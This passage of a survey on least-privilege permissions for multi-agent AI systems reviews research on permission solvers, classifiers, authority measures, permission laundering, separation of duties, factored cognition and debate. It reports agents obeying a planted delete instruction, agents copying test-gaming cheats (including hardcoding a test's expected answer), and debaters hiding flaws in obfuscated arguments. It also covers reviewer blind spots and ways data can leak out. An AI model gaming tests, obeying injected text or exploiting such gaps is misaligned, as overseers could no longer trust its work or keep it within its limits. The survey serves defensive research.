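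More reasoning didn't help. It made each model more consistent in its own kind of error, so that one kept granting too much and another too little. Yan and colleagues suggest that a single answer has to do two conflicting jobs, finding every necessary permission and rejecting every unnecessary one. They split the work into two stages:

1. The model simulates the task step by step and lists everything it might need.
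2. It then checks each entry, asking whether the task gives a reason for it and how sensitive it is.

This raised success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8% for models that had tended to grant too little access, and it made attacks less successful against every model tested. The 15.8% is the largest gain, so it is not a good estimate of a typical model's gain.

Shi and colleagues remove a permission and rerun the tests. This also measures which permissions a task needs rather than which it uses, but it requires a task that can be run many times. Three other approaches try to choose a good set of permissions before the work starts.

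### Calculating permissions from a plan

The first approach leaves the model to plan the work but gives the choice of permissions to ordinary software. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, designed it for agents that use services such as Gmail and Slack. These services bundle their operations into scopes, which are the permissions a user approves when connecting an app through OAuth. MiniScope works like this:

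1. The agent writes a plan listing the operations it intends to use.
2. A solver finds the cheapest set of scopes that allows all of them, counting the operations each scope permits as its cost.
3. The user approves or rejects any scope the agent doesn't already have.
4. MiniScope keeps the user's credentials, checks every call, and forwards only those that the approved scopes allow.

For the second step, let xᵥ be 1 if the solver selects scope v and 0 otherwise. The solver minimises

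Σᵥ cost(v) · xᵥ

subject to the condition that, for every operation i in the plan,

Σ xᵥ ≥ 1, taken over the scopes v that allow i

Choosing the narrowest scope for each operation separately can allow more operations than choosing scopes for the whole plan. Suppose scope A allows operations 1 and 3, scope B allows 2 and 4, and scope C allows 1, 2 and 5. For a plan that needs operations 1 and 2, the narrowest separate choices are A and B, which together allow four operations, while C alone allows three. Overlaps like this are common. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 operations can be authorised by more than one branch of the scope hierarchy.

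Zhu and colleagues also gave five language models the same plans and tables and asked them to choose the least privilege needed. On average, the models' choices allowed 1.03 to 2.19 times as many operations as the solver's, depending on the model and the complexity of the task. GPT-5's allowed at most 1.12 times as many, and newer models may do better. But software can do this calculation exactly, and MiniScope added only 1 to 6% to the running time, so there is little reason to use a model for it.

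People who configure permissions also grant more access than necessary. Zhu and colleagues found six over-privileged configurations among the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to outside services. For instance, ChatGPT's Gmail connector advertised read-only features but requested scopes that allowed 50 operations, including changing and deleting email, when scopes allowing 32 would have been enough.

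MiniScope trusts the user's decisions and the services' published descriptions of their scopes, but not the model or anything the services return. In one example, a user asks the agent to reply to an email that contains an instruction to delete it afterwards. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, so the user sees a request for full access to Gmail. The solver has found the smallest permission that covers the plan, but only the user can notice that the plan no longer matches what they asked for.

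MiniScope also can't stop misuse within an approved scope. In *PAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues criticise OAuth for this, because it can authorise an agent to transfer money but not specifically to transfer $100 to Bob. There can also be several minimal grants, as Xu found in Microsoft's and Google's tables, and counting operations is only one way to choose between them.

The solver would contribute little to the refactor, because a harness can grant access to individual files. The hard part is writing a correct plan, which means knowing which files each worker will need.

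### Learning from written procedures

The second approach trains the orchestrator to choose better. Ordinary records of successful work are poor training material for this because they show which files an agent opened but not which ones it needed. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) gets that information from skills, which are packages of written instructions for agents. A skill often states which tools and files each step uses.

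The training data came from a process with four stages:

1. A model, GLM-5.2, read a skill and wrote a concrete task with a step-by-step procedure.
2. An agent followed the procedure, delegating steps to subagents and giving each one an explicit grant. Access controls on the files made a bad grant likely to cause a failure.
3. A judge, also GLM-5.2, discarded runs with errors such as a wrong result or access to a protected file. It kept 2,871 of 4,413.
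4. The researchers removed the procedures and trained smaller models on the remaining records, so that those models had to infer the grants from the task.

The trained models were tested on ClawArena-Team. The table gives the results for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and for versions that left out one part of the method.

| Training | Tasks completed | Workspace precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 35.4% |
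| Full method | 56.6% | 59.5% |
| No step-by-step procedure | 53.5% | 38.3% |
| No filtering by the judge | 49.2% | 30.5% |
| Grants deleted from the records | 40.7% | 27.0% |

Without the procedures, the model kept most of the gain in completed tasks but lost nearly all the gain in precision. This is good evidence that the procedures taught the model to choose grants, rather than just making it a better agent overall. With the full method, the model had higher workspace precision than Fable 5 but completed far fewer tasks.

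In one test scenario, the task is to decide whether satellite images and survey records justify changing a boundary. The untrained model gave its legal analyst the whole documents folder and three tools, while the trained model gave the analyst one PDF and a tool for reading it. The trained model completed all five rounds, and the untrained model completed four.

The result has the same weakness as the benchmark because the score still counts files used. The method also depends on the skills describing the work correctly, and on a single model that both generated the examples and judged them. GPT-6 Sol agreed with the judge on 91% of a sample of 100, so the filtering doesn't seem to depend much on which model does it, but two models can make the same mistake. The orchestrator still chooses the grants while it works, so planted text that it has read can influence the choice.

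Training can also make an agent use less of the access it has. Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, trained a small Qwen model with rewards for finishing a task and penalties for exceeding a reviewed limit on what the task required. In 2,896 test runs, the share in which the agent exceeded that limit fell from 4.56% to 0.79%. The share it completed safely rose from 64.36% to 98.48%, so the agent wasn't just refusing to act.

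Those tests used the same kind of environment as the training. On an outside benchmark that tests whether agents switch to a more powerful tool after a failure, the trained model chose excessive privileges in 45.0% of cases and the original model in 45.2%. The main results also come from the best of three training runs. In a smaller test, the other two reached about 86% safe completion, compared with 97.63% for the best. Tu and Tu recommend using this training in addition to permission checks, not instead of them.

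### Classifying the task description

The third approach uses a separate model to predict permissions from the task description. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) compared this with the usual company practice of giving each role a fixed set of permissions. The test set had 600 tasks at a fictional company with six departments. Each task was labeled with the minimum permissions it needed from a list of 15.

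Noyan trained RoBERTa-large, a language model with only 355 million parameters, on 500 of the tasks and tested it on the other 100. The system grants a permission if the classifier's confidence passes a threshold, which is 0.8 for the riskiest permissions, 0.6 for the middle group and 0.4 for the least risky. Each permission in these groups adds 3, 2 or 1, respectively, to an agent's weighted exposure, so an agent with all 15 permissions has a weighted exposure of 31.

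| Source of the grant | Weighted exposure removed | Tasks denied something they needed |
|---|---|---|
| Role limits | 27.9% | 2% |
| Classifier | 84.2% | 21% |
| Both, granting only what they agree on | 84.4% | 23% |

The first column counts every permission removed, including those the task required, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. The extra 0.2 points from combining the two methods came entirely from removing permissions that two tasks needed. Even so, the classifier's grants were mostly sound. They left an average exposure of about 4.9 out of 31, compared with about 22 under role limits, and only 0.53 of that 4.9 was unnecessary.

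Under-granting, or denying a task permissions it needs, is the larger problem. Before the experiment, Noyan set a standard for practical use: fewer than 10% of tasks could be under-granted, and precision had to be at least 0.90. No setting met both. With all thresholds at 0.8, unnecessary exposure fell to 0.42, but 27% of tasks were under-granted. With the loosest thresholds, 16% were under-granted and unnecessary exposure rose to 0.97. Claude Haiku 4.5, given six examples and no training, under-granted 11% of tasks at one setting but over-granted 42%.

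Noyan prefers a classifier that errs towards denying risky permissions, since granting too few gives an attacker nothing. That makes sense for a company whose agents can ask for more, but it would be harder to accept in a job with many parts. If each of the 30 workers in the refactor independently had a 21% chance of lacking a permission it needed, about six would stall, and the chance of none stalling would be less than 0.1%.

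The classifier receives only the task description, so a malicious web page that the agent reads later can't expand the privileges it grants. But the system trusts that description completely, and Noyan acknowledges that the classifier will grant too many privileges if an attacker has altered it. This is a bigger concern for subtasks, because the orchestrator may write their descriptions after reading text an attacker planted.

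A description can also be honest but too vague. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) gave unclear instructions to five combinations of coding agent and model. The agents mostly guessed, and they crossed at least one boundary in 55.8 to 67.8% of runs. A request to "change `fetch_record` everywhere" names no files, so any grant based on that wording alone would also be a guess.

### Asking a person

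A person can resolve some of this uncertainty, but asking them about every action works badly. In Anthropic's experiment, most testers missed even a clearly dangerous command.

One remedy is to ask less often. MiniScope does this by requesting whole scopes, which the user can allow once, for the session, or permanently. Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail use with four kinds of user, ranging from one who always allows permanently to one who always allows once. They report that users had to confirm 18 to 60% of requests, depending on their kind. With a user simulated by a language model, MiniScope produced a quarter as many prompts as asking for approval of each operation.

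The simulation involved no real people, so it measures how often a prompt would appear, not whether anyone would read it. The drawback of fewer prompts is that each approval covers more operations, and a permanent one remains in force long after the task that required it. Zhu and colleagues deliberately chose fairly broad permissions because they feared that users faced with detailed requests would approve everything without reading.

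Another remedy is to let a model answer the requests. According to Tu and Tu, the classifier that Anthropic built for this missed 17% of 52 overeager actions. A model can also block actions that should be allowed. *SudoBench* (2026) tests whether agents respect the access rules of a fictional consulting firm. It concludes that models need training to fail less often on requests that the rules allow, and it recommends that ordinary software enforce any refusal that a program can check.

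In the refactor, ordinary software could decide most of the grants. A developer could approve one rule allowing each worker to edit the files in its package where a search found a call to `fetch_record`. The harness would apply the rule and bring only the exceptions to the developer, such as a request to edit a helper function that the search had missed. The developer would see a handful of requests instead of 120. Each would be unusual enough to deserve attention, but judging it would still require knowing why the worker requested the file.

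## How narrow permissions can add up to broad authority

Suppose every worker in the refactor receives exactly the privileges its subtask requires. It is tempting to conclude that the team as a whole can do little harm. That conclusion depends on four further assumptions:

1. Dividing a job among more agents also divides the authority over it.
2. Grants that are harmless separately are harmless together.
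3. An agent's influence ends when its subtask ends.
4. A bad piece of work affects only its own part of the job.

All four can fail, even when the harness enforces every grant correctly.

### When more agents hold the same authority

*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) measures authority by who can bring about a given outcome, such as deleting a file outside the project folder. For each outcome, it looks for minimal sufficient coalitions, which are groups of participants, human or AI, that can produce the outcome together but not if any member drops out.

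Their example is a bank that may owe a client compensation:

- In system A, the case handler has no access to payments. Nobody can pay the client, so there is no coalition.
- In system B, the case handler can pay directly. The handler alone is a coalition.
- In system C, the handler can only request a payment and a reviewer can only approve it. The coalition is the two of them together.

Moving from A to B adds authority. Moving from B to C keeps the payment possible but adds a check by requiring two participants, which Chen and colleagues call authority separation. If the bank instead gave a second handler direct access to payments, that would be authority replication, and either handler could pay alone.

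A score for each participant captures the difference. Let d(p, x) be the size of the smallest minimal coalition for outcome x that includes participant p. Over n outcomes, the participant's authority is

a(p) = (1/n) Σₓ 1/d(p, x)

An outcome adds nothing to a participant's score if no such coalition includes that participant. If the only outcome counted is paying the client, the handler in system B scores 1, while the handler and reviewer in system C score ½ each. Two handlers who can each pay alone both score 1, because adding the second does not lower the first's score.

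Chen and colleagues applied this to 13 configurations of three coding agents: Codex, OpenCode and Google's Gemini CLI. They used 599 outcomes, including reading private files, changing accounts and deploying software. The table shows seven of the configurations.

| Configuration | Outcomes possible | Possible for one participant alone |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, asking for approval | 597 | 318 |
| Codex, full access | 599 | 599 |
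| OpenCode, build mode | 537 | 537 |
| OpenCode, plan mode | 537 | 537 |
| Gemini CLI, default mode | 552 | 79 |
| Gemini CLI, default mode with model review | 552 | 11 |
| Gemini CLI, plan mode | 76 | 69 |

Full access lets a Codex agent cause only two more outcomes, but it removes the approval requirement for 279 others. A subagent can hold as much authority as its parent. In Codex, both score 0.764 when the user has to approve some actions and 1.000 under full access. Starting ten subagents creates ten more agents with the same authority.

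OpenCode's plan mode blocks the main agent's ordinary editing tool but permits the same outcomes as build mode, because the agent keeps an unsandboxed shell that can also change files. The agent can also delegate to subagents with the same shell access. Even the Explore subagent, whose role is to search code, matches the main agent's score of 0.896.

Gemini CLI's plan mode removes the shell, and the number of possible outcomes drops from 552 to 76. The CLI's Investigator subagent scores 0.115, compared with 0.527 for the main agent in default mode. A subagent can therefore have little authority, but giving it a modest role or blocking one of its tools doesn't achieve that if another tool can do the same thing.

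These counts apply to particular versions of the products. They cover which outcomes are possible, not how likely or harmful they are, and any route the researchers missed would raise the totals. The method also counts a reviewer as a full check even if that reviewer approves everything. A reviewer can also have authority of its own. In one Codex mode, the model that reviews requests could by itself bring about 134 of the outcomes, 104 of them reads.

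The same problem could undermine the refactor's exposure figures. If each of the 120 workers has an unrestricted shell for running tests, each can in effect change every file, even though its editing tool is limited to one.

### Harmless grants that combine

Agents with different permissions can do things together that none of them could do alone. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this on Android phones, called collusion. One app reads a user's email credentials and passes them to another app, which has internet access and sends them out, though neither app has both permissions.

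Common advice about dangerous combinations of capabilities concerns a single agent. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) limits an agent to two of three similar properties within a session. An orchestrator could follow this advice for every subagent by having one read the private files while another reads strangers' messages and replies to them. If those two subagents can send each other free text, together they still have all three properties.

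*ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls the general problem permission laundering. In its example, an agent reads a salary spreadsheet, fetches industry benchmarks from the web, summarises both and emails the summary to a distribution list. The agent has permission for each action, but the sequence sends confidential salary data out of the company.

ChainCaps attaches a budget to each piece of data, which is the set of destinations the data may still reach. When tool t turns inputs x₁ to xₖ into an output y, the output's budget is

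B(y) = Pass(t) ∩ B(x₁) ∩ … ∩ B(xₖ)

where Pass(t) is the set of destinations that the tool's policy allows for its output. If the salaries may go only to the user's screen and the benchmarks may go anywhere, the summary may go only to the screen, and ChainCaps blocks the email. An intersection can remove destinations but never add them, so no sequence of tools can restore a lost permission. FIDES combines its lists of permitted readers in a similar way.

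In tests with five models on 82 tasks, ChainCaps cut the success rate of attacks from 25–68%, depending on the model, to 0–4.8%. Agents still completed 96–100% of the harmless tasks. These tests involved chains of tool calls. A team of agents would also need software that keeps the budget attached when one agent messages another. Ji and colleagues built SEAgent, which does trace information across agents.

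ChainCaps can't detect which parts of a model's context the model used, so once an agent has read restricted data, the restriction applies to everything it writes. This blocks some legitimate work. On a difficult set of harmless scenarios, clearing the restriction at the start of each new task reduced wrongful blocks from 45% to 20%. This supports dividing jobs, because a worker with a fresh context carries no restrictions from earlier material.

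The budgets are only as good as the policies behind them. In a separate test, ChainCaps blocked every attack when experts wrote the policies but only 27.3% when the policies were naive. Karunanithi (2026), in *Per-Attack Blocking Hides Catalog Vulnerability*, argues that even a high blocking rate can be misleading, because one wrong policy is enough to let data out. If each of M policies is independently wrong with probability p, the chance that at least one is wrong is

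1 − (1 − p)ᴹ

With an error rate of 8%, the system blocks 92% of attacks regardless of how many tools it has. But in Karunanithi's simulations, the chance of at least one open route for leaking confidential data rose from 22% with 10 tools, three of which read such data, to 99% with 200 tools, 60 of which read it. Real errors are not independent, since an author who makes one policy too loose tends to do the same with others. Allowing for this lowered the figure for 200 tools to about 35%. Karunanithi also had 15 models write policies for 114 real tools. The policies blocked 89% of attacks, but nine of the 15 sets left at least one route open. An attacker would still have to find an open route before data could leak through it.

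If each of the refactor's 30 package workers independently had an 8% chance of receiving a dangerously wide grant, there would be about a 92% chance that at least one did. Using one rule to set all 30 grants would reduce that chance to 8%, but a mistake in the rule would then affect every worker.

Another way to prevent harmful combinations is to restrict what the agents can tell each other. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness built at Amazon that can split research on a private codebase between two agents. One can read the code but has no network access. The other can search the web but cannot read the code, and the two communicate only by mail. If the first agent's mail always totals k bytes, everything the second agent sends out can reveal at most 8k bits about the code. A 100-byte question leaks at most 800 bits, which is a tiny part of a codebase but enough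 for a password. The harness does not yet enforce this limit, which also assumes that the agents have no other channel, such as the timing of their messages.

### Authority carried by a worker's output

Code can run long after the agent that wrote it has lost its permissions. If a worker in the refactor adds a harmful line to a billing script, that line runs overnight with the script's access to the customer database, and the harness can't prevent this by revoking the worker's grant. Some of the attacks that still succeeded against ChainCaps similarly involved writing a script to be run later.

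The traditional countermeasure is separation of duties, which means dividing a sensitive operation so that nobody can complete it alone. Eisenach and colleagues apply this to code with the rule that no party both writes and runs the same bytes. It works in three stages:

1. A writer edits the file but cannot run it.
2. A gate approves the exact bytes by recording a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. The gate can be a person, the parent agent or a reviewing model with no tools. Any later edit cancels the approval.
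3. An executor runs only the approved bytes. It cannot change them, and it can write only to a fresh output folder.

A planted instruction can still make the writer produce harmful code, but the code does not run unless the gate approves it. An instruction that reaches the executor cannot change the code. Compiling is an exception because build tools may run parts of the source code while they process it, so the build needs its own sandbox, whichever component runs the finished program.

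The hash shows that nobody has changed the code since approval, but not that the code is safe. Eisenach and colleagues say that none of L3M's guarantees establishes that a patch is correct. In the refactor, the gate would have to catch one harmful line among changes to 400 calls. The roles also have to stay separate in practice, which is difficult if the agent that combines the workers' edits can both write to all the files and approve the result. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, warns that separation can become self-approval if agents can approve one another's requests.

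Jing also measured the effect of tying approval to a file's exact bytes. In a set of 31 tampering attempts, rechecking the file immediately before execution raised the block rate from 61% to 90%. The complete system reduced the success rate of a broader set of attacks from 98.3% to 7.7%, but it also refused 11.1% of harmless tasks. Much of the protection came from an operating-system sandbox. Without it, 30.8% of the attacks succeeded.

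Eisenach and colleagues measured how two restrictions affected Claude Opus 5 on 37 terminal tasks. The agent solved 41.7% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts with a shell, and 27.0% without one. Having a second model review each shell command left the success rate about the same but required roughly 85% more model calls and 50% more tokens. They did not measure these effects for a related restriction, separating writers from executors.

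The full rule would probably delay the refactor further. A worker that cannot run its own edit has to hand the file over, wait for the test results and repeat this after each failure.

### How cheating spreads between agents

Agents can also pass on bad habits through the work they share. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied agents that cheat to pass an automated check. In 17 experiments, about 20,000 agents worked on programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions told agents not to write code to fit particular tests and to report any task they could not complete.

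Each agent had the same five tools and worked in a private copy of the task. In the team experiments, it could also read a record of its teammates' submissions, usually labelled accepted or rejected. Most experiments used the model GPT-5.6 Luna.

Working alone, 7% of the Luna agents cheated. In teams, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. The agents who saw the cheat had the same permissions as before, but they now knew a way to pass a test that every honest solution failed, which may be part of the reason they copied it.

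Rejecting cheats did not always stop agents that saw them from cheating too. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one in the record also cheated. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each could see the unlabelled work of six neighbours. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others.

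Some results are more reassuring. None of the 3,055 agents cheated when the networks moved on to a second problem. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in any condition, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. But telling single agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted led 30 of 68 to cheat, even though they had seen no example of cheating.

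Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and none of the problems could be solved honestly, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often cheating would spread in ordinary work. But they are strong evidence that cheating can spread without any change in permissions, because in several comparisons only the contents of the record differed.

In the refactor, a worker whose test keeps failing might add a line that checks for the test's customer number and returns the expected answer. The worker has permission to edit that file, so the harness allows the change. Other workers looking for an example could then copy the line from the shared code.

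Starting each worker with a fresh context may limit this. After seeing an accepted cheat, agents that continued in the same conversation cheated again on a new problem 70% of the time. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, close to the 32% for agents whose predecessor had seen no cheat.

Warnings from honest agents also reduced cheating, provided they came early. With one cheater in an unlabelled record, 61 of 80 agents cheated. That number fell to 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But once the record had labelled a cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. Vaid therefore recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests. In the refactor, that would require tests that none of the workers can read.

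## Factored cognition and whether thinking can be divided

Workers with narrow permissions usually see less of the job, and hiding tests from them is one example of this trade-off. In the refactor, a worker that can read only the billing package has to choose a timeout without seeing the code elsewhere that starts the overnight run. Limiting what each worker reads is practical only if workers who each see a small part of a problem can still solve it together.

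Researchers have studied this question under the name factored cognition. They wanted a way to supervise AI systems on questions too large for any one person to judge, a goal that had little to do with permissions.

### A person consulting copies of themselves

In 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described a thought experiment. A person answers questions with the help of a machine, and the machine answers exactly as that person would if they had the same machine. In effect, the person consults a copy of themselves, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano called this HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". Each copy thinks only a little, but the whole tree of copies might answer questions far too hard for any one person.

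Iterated amplification trains a model to approximate such a tree. The researcher Beth Barnes explained the method on the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021). A first model learns to imitate a person doing small tasks. The person then answers larger questions by passing parts of them to that model, and a second model learns to imitate the two working together. The second model imitates a tree two levels deep, and each further round adds a level.

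Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, tried the method on five artificial problems. One used a permutation σ, a fixed reshuffling of up to 64 items, and asked where item x ends up after many reshuffles. The question divides in half:

σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x))

To find an item's position after 40 reshuffles, the system divides the question in two. It first finds the item's position after 20 reshuffles, then finds where an item starting from there would be after 20 more. On all five problems, the model learned almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to divide a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers.

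For each problem, the researchers wrote an algorithm to divide it. As they point out, the experiment therefore didn't test whether people can divide real problems. That depends on whether the problem splits into parts, each part fits in a small context, the answers can be recombined, and an error in one part doesn't ruin the whole.

Christiano and colleagues could rely on a fairly weak version of these premises. A team of copies has to do only slightly better than a single copy, because each round of training builds on the last. They also expected the trained model to stop dividing a problem and treat it as a whole where that is more efficient. A team of agents doing the refactor can rely on neither, because it has to finish the job with its parts still separate.

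### Ought's experiments with people

Ought (2018), a non-profit research organisation, set out to test whether people could answer hard questions by working on small pieces without knowing "the big picture". The factored cognition hypothesis is that complex thinking can be divided into self-contained subtasks. These subtasks must be so self-contained that someone working on part of a physics problem shouldn't need to know that the problem is about physics.

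*Solving Math Problems by Relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, describes a relay experiment in which 103 volunteer programmers worked on 40 mathematical programming puzzles from September to November 2018. Each player had ten minutes with a shared document and some code, then passed both to a player who was new to the puzzle. The players solved four puzzles in 48 hours of work. Goldhaber and Evans estimate that one player alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for each puzzle.

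The comparison is weaker evidence against relay than it seems. Only 25 of the puzzles had chains of more than five players, so many attempts stopped before a lone programmer would have finished. Some players might have failed even without the time limit. Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that relay is probably less efficient when the players are inexperienced.

In the longest chain, which had 41 players, one wrong line of code survived to the end because nobody could find it in a ten-minute turn. One player recalled sometimes receiving a ten-page document and spending the whole turn reading it. They made the most progress when someone had left a clear next step that required no knowledge of the puzzle, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Finding a bug often required understanding both the puzzle and the code. In the refactor, adding an argument is like writing the prime test, and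 working out why a package's tests fail is more like finding the bug.

Ought's other early experiment enforced the division. Participants answered reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam, by breaking each question into a tree of smaller ones, usually with 90 seconds for each piece. Ought (2018) reported in December that questions which take one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours this way. Participants completed only a few in their one-hour sessions, though Ought thought they could learn to solve such questions reliably with more time and practice.

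### Judging an answer in pieces

In 2019 Ought switched from producing answers to checking them. Its *What we do and why* (2019) gives two of the reasons: checking is often easier than solving, and dividing any interesting task had required extremely large trees of subtasks.

In the new experiments, a judge had to decide what a music reviewer thought of an album, but could read at most 650 characters. Two experts had read the whole review. One gave an honest answer, and the other tried to make a false one convincing. The judge could ask up to six questions, and the experts' answers to each question went to a new judge with the same limits. The trees of questions still grew very large. One ran for more than two months, with 22 participants and 195 assignments, and never reached an answer. Ought acknowledged that it had not shown the method to work reliably.

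A simpler experiment followed, using trees with at most two levels. Ought (2020) asked experts to read film reviews by Roger Ebert and write claims about them, some clearly true and some clearly false. The expert supported each claim with subclaims and quotations, and a second expert picked quotations against it. Each judge saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. The system accepted a claim only if every step passed.

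With two-level trees, it accepted 10 of 24 true claims and 1 of 25 false ones. The result is promising, but the researchers chose the cut-off for passing a step after seeing the data. At another setting, 40% of the claims it accepted were false. The judges also disagreed widely about the same steps.

Many of the errors came from missing context. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats", which the reviewer meant as insults to immature adults. Other parts of the review made their age clear, for instance by mentioning that one was a college graduate, but no short quotation did. A judge who saw only the quotations could not tell that context was missing.

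A worker in the refactor could make the same mistake about a function named `quick_lookup` that only an overnight job uses. Ought gave each piece to several people, which helps with careless errors, and later systems have used voting on million-step tasks. Voting helps much less when every voter lacks the same fact.

### Recursive language models

Language models then took over the workers' role. In 2021 OpenAI researchers trained a model to summarise books by summarising short passages and then summarising the summaries. In 2023 Ought answered questions about research papers using iterated decomposition, a method in which people examined the steps to find which one had failed and needed dividing further. In both cases, people designed the division for a particular kind of task.

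A recursive language model chooses the division itself. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, store the input as a variable in a programming environment and tell the model little more than its length and how it begins. The model then works as follows:

1. It writes code to search the text or cut it into pieces.
2. The code calls a model on each piece, if necessary thousands of times in a loop.
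3. The environment stores the answers as variables, and the model sees only a short extract of anything the code prints.
4. The model writes more code to combine the answers, and repeats the process until it has a result.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on four tasks with long inputs, using GPT-5 as the main model and the smaller GPT-5-mini for the pieces. CodeQA consists of questions about a code repository. BrowseComp-Plus requires combining facts from several of 1,000 documents. OOLONG requires classifying nearly every line of a text and adding up the results, and OOLONG-Pairs requires considering nearly every pair of lines. The table gives scores out of 100.

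| Method | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Input stored as a variable, no calls on pieces | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| One level of calls | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Two levels | 66.0 | 92.0 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| Three levels | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

GPT-5 alone scored zero on BrowseComp-Plus because the documents were far too long for its context. On that task and on CodeQA, most of the improvement came from keeping the input outside the context and searching it with code. Dividing the thinking added little there, but much more on OOLONG and OOLONG-Pairs, where the model makes the same small judgement about every line and a program can combine the results. Those two tests had only 50 and 20 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

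The division also cost more on OOLONG, where the average query cost $0.43 with one level of calls and $0.14 with GPT-5 alone.

A weaker model, Qwen3-Coder, did worse with more levels. Its score on CodeQA fell from 66.0 with no calls on pieces to 44.0 with three levels. Zhang and colleagues attribute its general decline at greater depth to programming mistakes that spread to further calls with each extra level. CodeQA is the closest of the four tasks to the refactor, and its results give the least support for dividing the thinking more finely.

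### Finding the right division

Another of their experiments separates a model's ability to solve the parts of a problem from its ability to find them. It used LongCoT-mini, a set of hard reasoning problems whose parts depend on one another. GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% of the problems on its own, 50.6% as a recursive model, and 65.6% as a recursive model with hints about how to divide each problem.

Despite the overall improvement, the recursive model's score without the hints fell from 26.0% to 5.6% in mathematics and from 40.4% to 11.0% in computer science. With the hints, the scores rose to 32.0% and 46.0%, both higher than the model achieved alone. The problems could be divided, but the model often failed to find a good way to divide them. An orchestrator that splits the refactor by package would face the same risk if the real dependencies ran between packages.

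*Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) repeated part of the original study with two other models and found that dividing a task can hurt the performance of a model that does well without it. On OOLONG texts of up to about 65,000 tokens, Kimi K2 scored 86.6% alone, 60.0% with one level of calls and 55.0% with two. DeepSeek v3.2 found a phrase hidden in a long text 100% of the time alone and 70% of the time with two levels of calls, while its average time rose from 3.6 to 344.5 seconds. In one failure, the system was asked for the "magic numbers" mentioned in the text and returned a list of constants from nuclear physics.

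Each figure comes from one run of 20 questions, so the exact sizes are uncertain. Some of the lost points came from answers in the wrong format, but these still count against division because every call adds an output that another program or model has to interpret.

*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) makes a theoretical case for deep recursion. It compares models whose contexts grow no faster than some power of the problem's size. An ordinary model with such a context can solve only problems in the class P, where the time needed is also limited to a power of the size. A recursive model can solve problems in EXPTIME, where the time can grow exponentially. Recursion with a fixed number of levels adds no more than summarising a single context does.

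These theorems describe what a suitable model could compute, but a trained model may fall far short of that. The theorems for ordinary and shallow models also assume a context at least as long as the problem. They therefore show how recursion can save working memory, but they don't establish how little of a problem each worker needs to see.

### Obfuscated arguments

Division can also help someone hide an error on purpose. Barnes and Christiano reported this in *Debate update* (2020) after testing debate, a method in which two participants defend different answers before a judge who knows less than they do. The participants divide their arguments into smaller claims, and the judge has to examine only the claim in dispute. The hope was that an honest debater could always lead the judge to the other side's mistake.

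In experiments with people arguing about physics questions, a dishonest debater could often build an argument that was wrong but whose flaw nobody could find. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument. They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a very large number that a standard test shows to be the product of smaller primes. The dishonest debater argues that it has no prime factors:

1. It has no prime factor smaller than some number X.
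2. It has no prime factor larger than X.
3. Therefore it has no prime factors.

The conclusion follows from the two claims, and neither claim is obviously wrong. The honest debater knows that at least one is false but can't tell which. A debater who could always tell could find the factors by narrowing down X, which is too hard to compute. The dishonest debater doesn't know where the flaw is either, so questioning that debater wouldn't reveal it.

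Barnes and Christiano consider this example too simple to fool a real judge, who could learn to distrust arguments of that form. They also give a general recipe, in which the dishonest debater picks a claim that would probably be true if their answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that this claim supports the answer, then defends the claim in the same way. After many rounds, the debater has either arrived at something true or collected enough plausible false claims to support almost anything.

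Checking a sample of the steps doesn't help much. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false, a judge who checks 20 at random has a 2% chance of finding it. An honest argument of the same length looks almost identical to the judge, because every step the judge checks is sound and the other side can still insist there is a flaw somewhere.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough to check for flaws or robust enough to hold despite a few. They expect the same problem to limit iterated amplification. It undermines the premise that errors stay contained, because the whole conclusion depends on the false step, however small.

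### The prover-estimator reply

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a different form of debate, in which the honest side no longer has to find the flaw:

1. The prover makes a claim and divides it into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives a probability that each subclaim is true.
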